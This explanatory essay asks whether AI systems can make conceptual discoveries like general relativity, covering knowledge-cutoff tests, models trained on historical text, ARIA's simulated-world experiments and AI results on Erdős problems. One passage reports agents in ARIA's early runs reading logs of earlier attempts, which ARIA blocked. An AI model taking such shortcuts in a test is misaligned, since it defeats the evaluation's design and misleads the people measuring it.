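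Training could bring back some of the pressure to conform. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score a model's answers during training. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about an answer, or when several answers were about equally good. A model trained on those scores may learn to prefer one answer where people would have accepted several. An AI scientist trained this way might avoid unpopular hypotheses even though it would have no career to protect.

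## What AI systems have rediscovered and discovered

One way to test whether an AI can reach a new framework is to withhold an old discovery from it and see whether it makes the discovery again. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis says a system that could do this would be an AGI.

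A more detailed proposal from May 2026 would work like this:

1. Developers submit their system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. An expert committee chooses a past breakthrough and collects everything people knew before it, leaving out everything they learned later.
3. The testers describe the problem that scientists faced at the time, without pointing to the clues that turned out to matter.
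4. The system can ask for experiments, and the testers supply the results if people could have done those experiments at the time.
5. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

The third step is difficult because a tester who even mentions Mercury's orbit gives away a clue. The last step may be difficult too. If a system came up with something like Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, which makes the standard predictions but describes the world differently, the judges would have to decide whether it had passed.

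One success would show only that a system could reach the discovery from what people knew. If 100 systems were given the same library and 90 found general relativity, while the other ten found nothing or a different theory, that would be better evidence about whether the discovery was inevitable than any list of multiple discoveries.

### How Einstein found general relativity

Newton's theory of gravity was hardly in crisis in 1911. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a Google DeepMind essay that draws on the work of the historian John Norton, mentions only one known anomaly. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 574 arcseconds a century, and the pull of the other planets explained all but 43 arcseconds, about a hundredth of a degree. Astronomers suspected that an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan, caused the rest. This was a sensible guess, since similar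 reasoning had led them to Neptune in 1846.

Einstein was more troubled by a conflict between theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but in special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, no influence can travel faster than light. In 1907, while writing a review article, he realized that someone falling off a roof would not feel gravity. Likewise, someone in a sealed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects hit the floor just as they do on Earth. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that all objects fall at the same rate, which was a coincidence in Newton's theory. Einstein concluded that, within a small enough region, gravity and acceleration have the same effects.

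In 1912 Einstein asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, to help him turn this idea into a theory of curved space and time. They soon found equations very close to the final ones, but rejected them because they didn't seem to agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak and unchanging. Einstein and Grossmann had made a wrong assumption about what a weak, unchanging field looks like.

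They published a worse theory in 1913, and Einstein spent the next two years trying to justify it. By the summer of 1915 he knew that it got Mercury's orbit wrong and couldn't handle rotation. He went back to his earlier approach that autumn and presented four papers in four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth, on 25 November, contained the final equations.

Zahavy thinks a present-day AI could have avoided this delay by checking what happens when different assumptions are removed. He lists seven main requirements that Einstein set for the theory, so there are only 127 ways to drop one or more of them. But Einstein was right to require agreement with Newton's law for weak gravity. His mistake was an unstated assumption about how to meet that requirement, and a program that could only drop whole requirements would have discarded the correct one and kept searching. A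 much smarter physicist might have spotted the hidden assumption in an afternoon, but Einstein was one of the ablest physicists in history, and it took him more than two years.

A 1911 cutoff also has a problem. Einstein had published his idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907, and the mathematics of curved space was already decades old. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would therefore start with what was arguably the most original idea in the theory. To test whether a model could think of that idea itself, researchers would have to cut off its training text before the end of 1907.

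The last step also looks more inevitable than the first. David Hilbert was close to the final equations in November 1915, after hearing Einstein lecture that summer, but nobody else seems to have had Einstein's 1907 idea independently. A system starting from 1911 could also take a different route. In 1912 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström proposed a simpler theory of gravity that fitted special relativity. Until astronomers measured the bending of starlight in 1919, the main observation against his theory was the same tiny shift in Mercury's orbit.

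### Models trained on old text

Researchers can't run Hassabis's test on an ordinary language model, because its training data already covers relativity. Fine-tuning the model on old books doesn't remove what it learned earlier, so *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper about a model of classical Chinese, treats one such fine-tuned model as having no real knowledge cutoff. Researchers have to train a new model from scratch on old text instead.

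The most direct attempt so far is Machina Mirabilis, a project by Michael Hla. His model, GPT-1900, has about 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). He trained it on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of old text. He then gave it more physics texts and used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely, to train it to reason about experiments that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain.

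The prompts described evidence about radioactive decay, the light given off by hot objects, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. These topics have more to do with quantum theory than with gravity. The model had to explain why its physics failed. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's description of an intermediate version, reports that this version scored 0.58 on his own physics evaluation and that a later version performed best.

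Even a higher score would be hard to interpret. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard model's training data included some text from after 1900, so Hla trained another version without it. The prompts also helped the model a lot by giving it three of the puzzles that led to modern physics. A physicist in 1899 would have had to pick these out from many puzzling results, most of which turned out to be errors or to have mundane explanations.

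*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test, because general relativity had been famous for over a decade by 1931. Its developers suggest testing it on later advances instead, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but report no results.

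Researchers tested whether models like Talkie could write computer programs after seeing a few examples. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a program that shifts every letter five places forward in the alphabet, Talkie changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce one that shifts the letters back. This is a tiny achievement, but Talkie could not have learned it from any book from 1930.

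Leakage of later information is a serious problem for all such models. Talkie has learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and it has learned something about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. This information can enter the training data through misdated documents and through the modern introductions and footnotes often added to old books. Levine and colleagues filtered their data for anachronisms, but some got through. They also used modern Claude models to teach Talkie to hold a conversation, which could have introduced later information too. Even one footnote explaining relativity could spoil a test of scientific discovery.

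It's also hard to prove that nothing has leaked. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. Its developers wrote questions about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. If a model trained on text up to 1913 can answer a question about 1950, later text has leaked into its training data. But a model that knows very little history will fail the questions about 1950 even if a few modern documents got in. TypewriterLM's cutoff is close to the one Hassabis wants, but it was trained on English text, and Einstein wrote his papers in German.

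### Why failure by a small model shows little

So far these models are too weak for us to learn much from their failures. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. Talkie scored about 20% on the knowledge questions, while the modern models Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 94% and 98%. A model is unlikely to revolutionise the physics of its period if it can't reliably recall what people knew then.

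Some of this weakness comes from the data. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70%. They think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Building a model with a 1911 cutoff that is as capable as today's best systems would therefore require a much better way of learning from limited text.

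Suppose a small model would fail Hassabis's test 99.9% of the time if discovery needs only enough intelligence, and 100% of the time if it needs something more. Seeing the model fail would then be almost no evidence that discovery needs something more, because it would raise the odds of that view by a factor of only 1.001.

### Simulated worlds with different laws

Researchers can avoid leakage by inventing the laws the AI has to discover. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, describes such a test. ARIA staff built five virtual worlds. Each world had about five rules that would be completely atypical on Earth, and three to six simulated instruments for studying them.

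They then built Albert, a system of AI agents in which one makes the first observations, another proposes several hypotheses, a third decides which to test, and a fourth runs the experiment. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours pass. ARIA ran each language model three times in each world and counted the rules in its best attempt.

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
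| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Physics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |

No model found all the rules in ecology, genetics or physics. Newer models did much better than older ones, though, with a large improvement in the six months before June 2026.

The scoring is generous. If a model has a 20% chance of finding every rule in a single attempt, it has a 49% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. ARIA also didn't penalize wrong rules, so a long list of guesses could score as well as a careful theory. Even so, these models found some laws that weren't in their training data, which counts against the view that they can only repeat what they have read.

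The results also show how hard it is to say which of two models is more intelligent. GPT-5.5 found many more of the rules in chemistry, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with causal relationships. That second difference was only one rule, which could easily be luck with only three attempts. If it isn't luck, the model that is better at chemistry would make some other discoveries later than the one that is worse at it.

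We can't tell from this whether any of the rules required a new concept, because ARIA keeps them secret so that they don't end up in training data. A rule can be very strange without being conceptually new. For example, "metals shrink when heated, but only in the dark" is false on Earth, yet anyone who knows about metals, heat and light can understand it. Einstein, by contrast, had to change what he meant by gravity.

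In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of thinking further or doing their own experiments. Reading the logs was a sensible way to learn the rules, but ARIA had to block it to keep the attempts independent.

In a second test, Albert had to mix 40 compounds to make the best possible material without running too many experiments. Letting it write its own software, or keep notes on strategies that had worked, barely improved its scores. In some runs it got stuck for a long time trying to fix its own programs.

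### Zahavy's argument that language models can't make the jump

Zahavy uses the history of general relativity to argue that language models can't make discoveries like Einstein's. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. There are three kinds of inference. Deduction works out what given statements imply, induction generalises from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising.
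2. Language models are good at induction and are quickly getting better at deduction.
3. Induction couldn't have led to general relativity, because almost no data disagreed with Newton.
4. Deduction couldn't have led to it either, because it can't supply the assumptions that it starts from.
5. Einstein therefore needed abduction, and he did it by imagining what a falling person would experience.
6. Language models work with text and have no physical experience to imagine, so they can't make this jump.

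If a bacterium without any pumps survives an antibiotic, a researcher who suggests that it might be lying dormant is using abduction.

The third premise is right about the data. Developers train a model by reducing the errors in its predictions, and Newton's theory made almost no errors. A system trained only to fit the data might have assumed that the planet Vulcan existed and stopped there. But a contradiction can also show that a theory is wrong. Newton's theory contradicted special relativity, and Zahavy accepts that an AI could notice this, much as it might find a bug in a program. He rightly replies that finding a contradiction isn't the same as resolving it, but finding one does show a researcher where to look.

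The last two premises are weaker. They rely heavily on Einstein's descriptions of his own thinking, and the fact that he used physical imagination doesn't show that it was necessary. His sealed box takes only a few sentences to describe, and we can follow the argument without having been in one. A language model can also write a program that simulates the box. Even if the program used only Newton's laws, dropped objects would behave the same way whether the box was accelerating or standing on Earth. The model would still have to work out why this mattered, but it wouldn't need to feel itself falling.

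Zahavy also concedes that a modern language model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. He says that ARC puzzles, in which the solver must work out a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap, so a model that solves them must be capable of some abduction. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences and thinks that AI systems which can act in realistic simulated worlds might overcome the problem. His argument is therefore about one kind of machine and does not address whether intelligence in general is enough.

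### Shalyt and colleagues on judging ideas

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree that AI hasn't made a discovery like general relativity, but they don't think a lack of creativity is to blame. They divide discoveries in physics into three categories:

- **Category A** covers new solutions, predictions and devices. AI examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and programs that forecast the weather.
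- **Category B** covers new equations and laws. AI has found a candidate formula for how dark matter is concentrated around galaxies, for instance.
- **Category C** covers new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or general relativity. They know of no AI discovery in this category.

Shalyt and colleagues think that AI has developed in the opposite direction from physics. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses without knowing why they happened, Kepler found equations for the planets' orbits, and Newton explained them with general principles. Early AI programs for physics looked for equations, but the best-known recent ones make excellent predictions without providing any theory. They attribute this largely to what people have chosen to build, so it may reflect developers' priorities more than AI's abilities.

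On their view, a machine that can search enough possibilities can easily produce new ideas. Judging whether an idea will be worth the effort is harder, and good physicists seldom write down how they do this, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards the views that most experts hold, which could add to the narrowing of research topics that Hao and colleagues describe. A model that gives up an idea whenever the textbooks disagree would not have worked on relativity for a decade, as Einstein did.

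If Zahavy is right, a faster or larger model of the same kind would still have no chance of making the jump, but if Shalyt and colleagues are right, better judgement would raise the chance. Greater intelligence would then help, because intelligence as used here includes selecting good candidates.

The absence of Category C discoveries is only weak evidence for either view, because people rarely make them. If the world's physicists made one every ten years on average, any three-year period would have a 74% chance of containing none. The categories are also blurred. Shalyt and colleagues point out that the first exact solution of Einstein's equations is technically in Category A, though it led physicists to black holes.

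### Open problems in mathematics

AI has achieved the most in mathematics, where a computer can check many of the results, such as proofs written in the language Lean. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result is important (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrongly said that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published.

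The results of 2026 are much more impressive. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős thought that for very large numbers of points, the maximum number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that it can grow faster than that. According to Shalyt and colleagues, the model did this by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics, so only the combination was new, not the concepts.

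In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found using Claude Fable 5. The conjecture says that if a map made from polynomials passes a standard test for being reversible near every point, another polynomial map will reverse it everywhere. Mathematicians had missed the counterexample for decades. It was hard to understand at first, but people later worked out a geometric explanation and generalised it.

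On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. According to the programmer Willison (2026), the company said it spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. Astra's success rate would be 50% if it tried 20 problems in total, but 2% if it tried 500. None of the ten results had been peer reviewed at the time.

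### How often AI solves a hard problem

The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that most evidence of this kind doesn't come from controlled experiments. According to the summary in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), he objected that companies announce successes but not failures, often don't disclose what they spent, and leave it unclear how much mathematicians helped or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

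Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark built to deal with these difficulties. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, chose the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still unsolved. A model could try each problem only once, spending up to $300 and working for up to three days, and had to submit its proof in Lean.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then let Astra try again, with larger budgets and some changes to the setup, and it eventually solved five problems. These are its results over all attempts:

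| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Most of the other problems got two to five attempts, all of which failed. The computing cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

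This is some of the best evidence available that a more capable model can find what weaker ones miss, because every model had the same problems, tools and budget. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so luck doesn't explain its success. If each of the other four models had a 50% chance of solving each of these two problems, all eight attempts would fail only 0.4% of the time.

The harder problems also show why a stronger model won't always outperform a weaker one. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving problem 548 in a single attempt and a weaker model had a one-in-ten chance, only the weaker model would solve it about 7% of the time.

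The scores may understate what the models can do, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. The disproof of Erdős's 1946 conjecture takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mostly because it includes a proof of an advanced result that wasn't yet in Lean's library.

Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a collection that OpenAI released that month. The collection contains 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that the results without such proofs could contain errors. We can't calculate the model's success rate without knowing how many problems it tried. But Bloom chose his list before the release, so we do know that a quarter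 of a fixed set of hard problems were solved within about three months, counting all methods and regardless of cost.

### New ideas or new questions

Solving an open problem doesn't always take a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to familiar techniques. They make an exception for three famous ones, including the 1946 conjecture. Even a famous problem may be solved by a small change that everybody overlooked, and mathematicians can take a long time to decide whether a proof contains something new. Bloom thinks solutions to the problems on his list will probably contain important new ideas, but he doesn't claim to know this in advance.

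It's also unclear how often the older models failed because they weren't capable enough. One of Astra's ten results in August was a proof that "nonsofic" groups exist, which are infinite algebraic structures that finite ones can't approximate in a certain way. The blogger thezvi cites a report in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two earlier models, Sol and Fable, have since proved this too. He suggests that often the main obstacle was that nobody had asked the right question.

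This comparison favors the older models a little, because anyone who asked them after the announcement already knew that a proof existed and what the answer was. Models that could search the web might even have found Astra's proof. But if the older models did find their own proofs, greater intelligence mattered less to this discovery than somebody's decision to try.

Choosing what to try is also where these tests give AI the most help. Erdős and other mathematicians wrote down the problems decades ago, and Bloom picked the best ones. Deutsch would say that the hardest part of a discovery is often finding the problem, as Einstein did when almost every physicist was satisfied with Newton's theory of gravity. A test of that ability would have to let the AI choose its own questions, and mathematicians might need years to decide whether those questions were worth asking.
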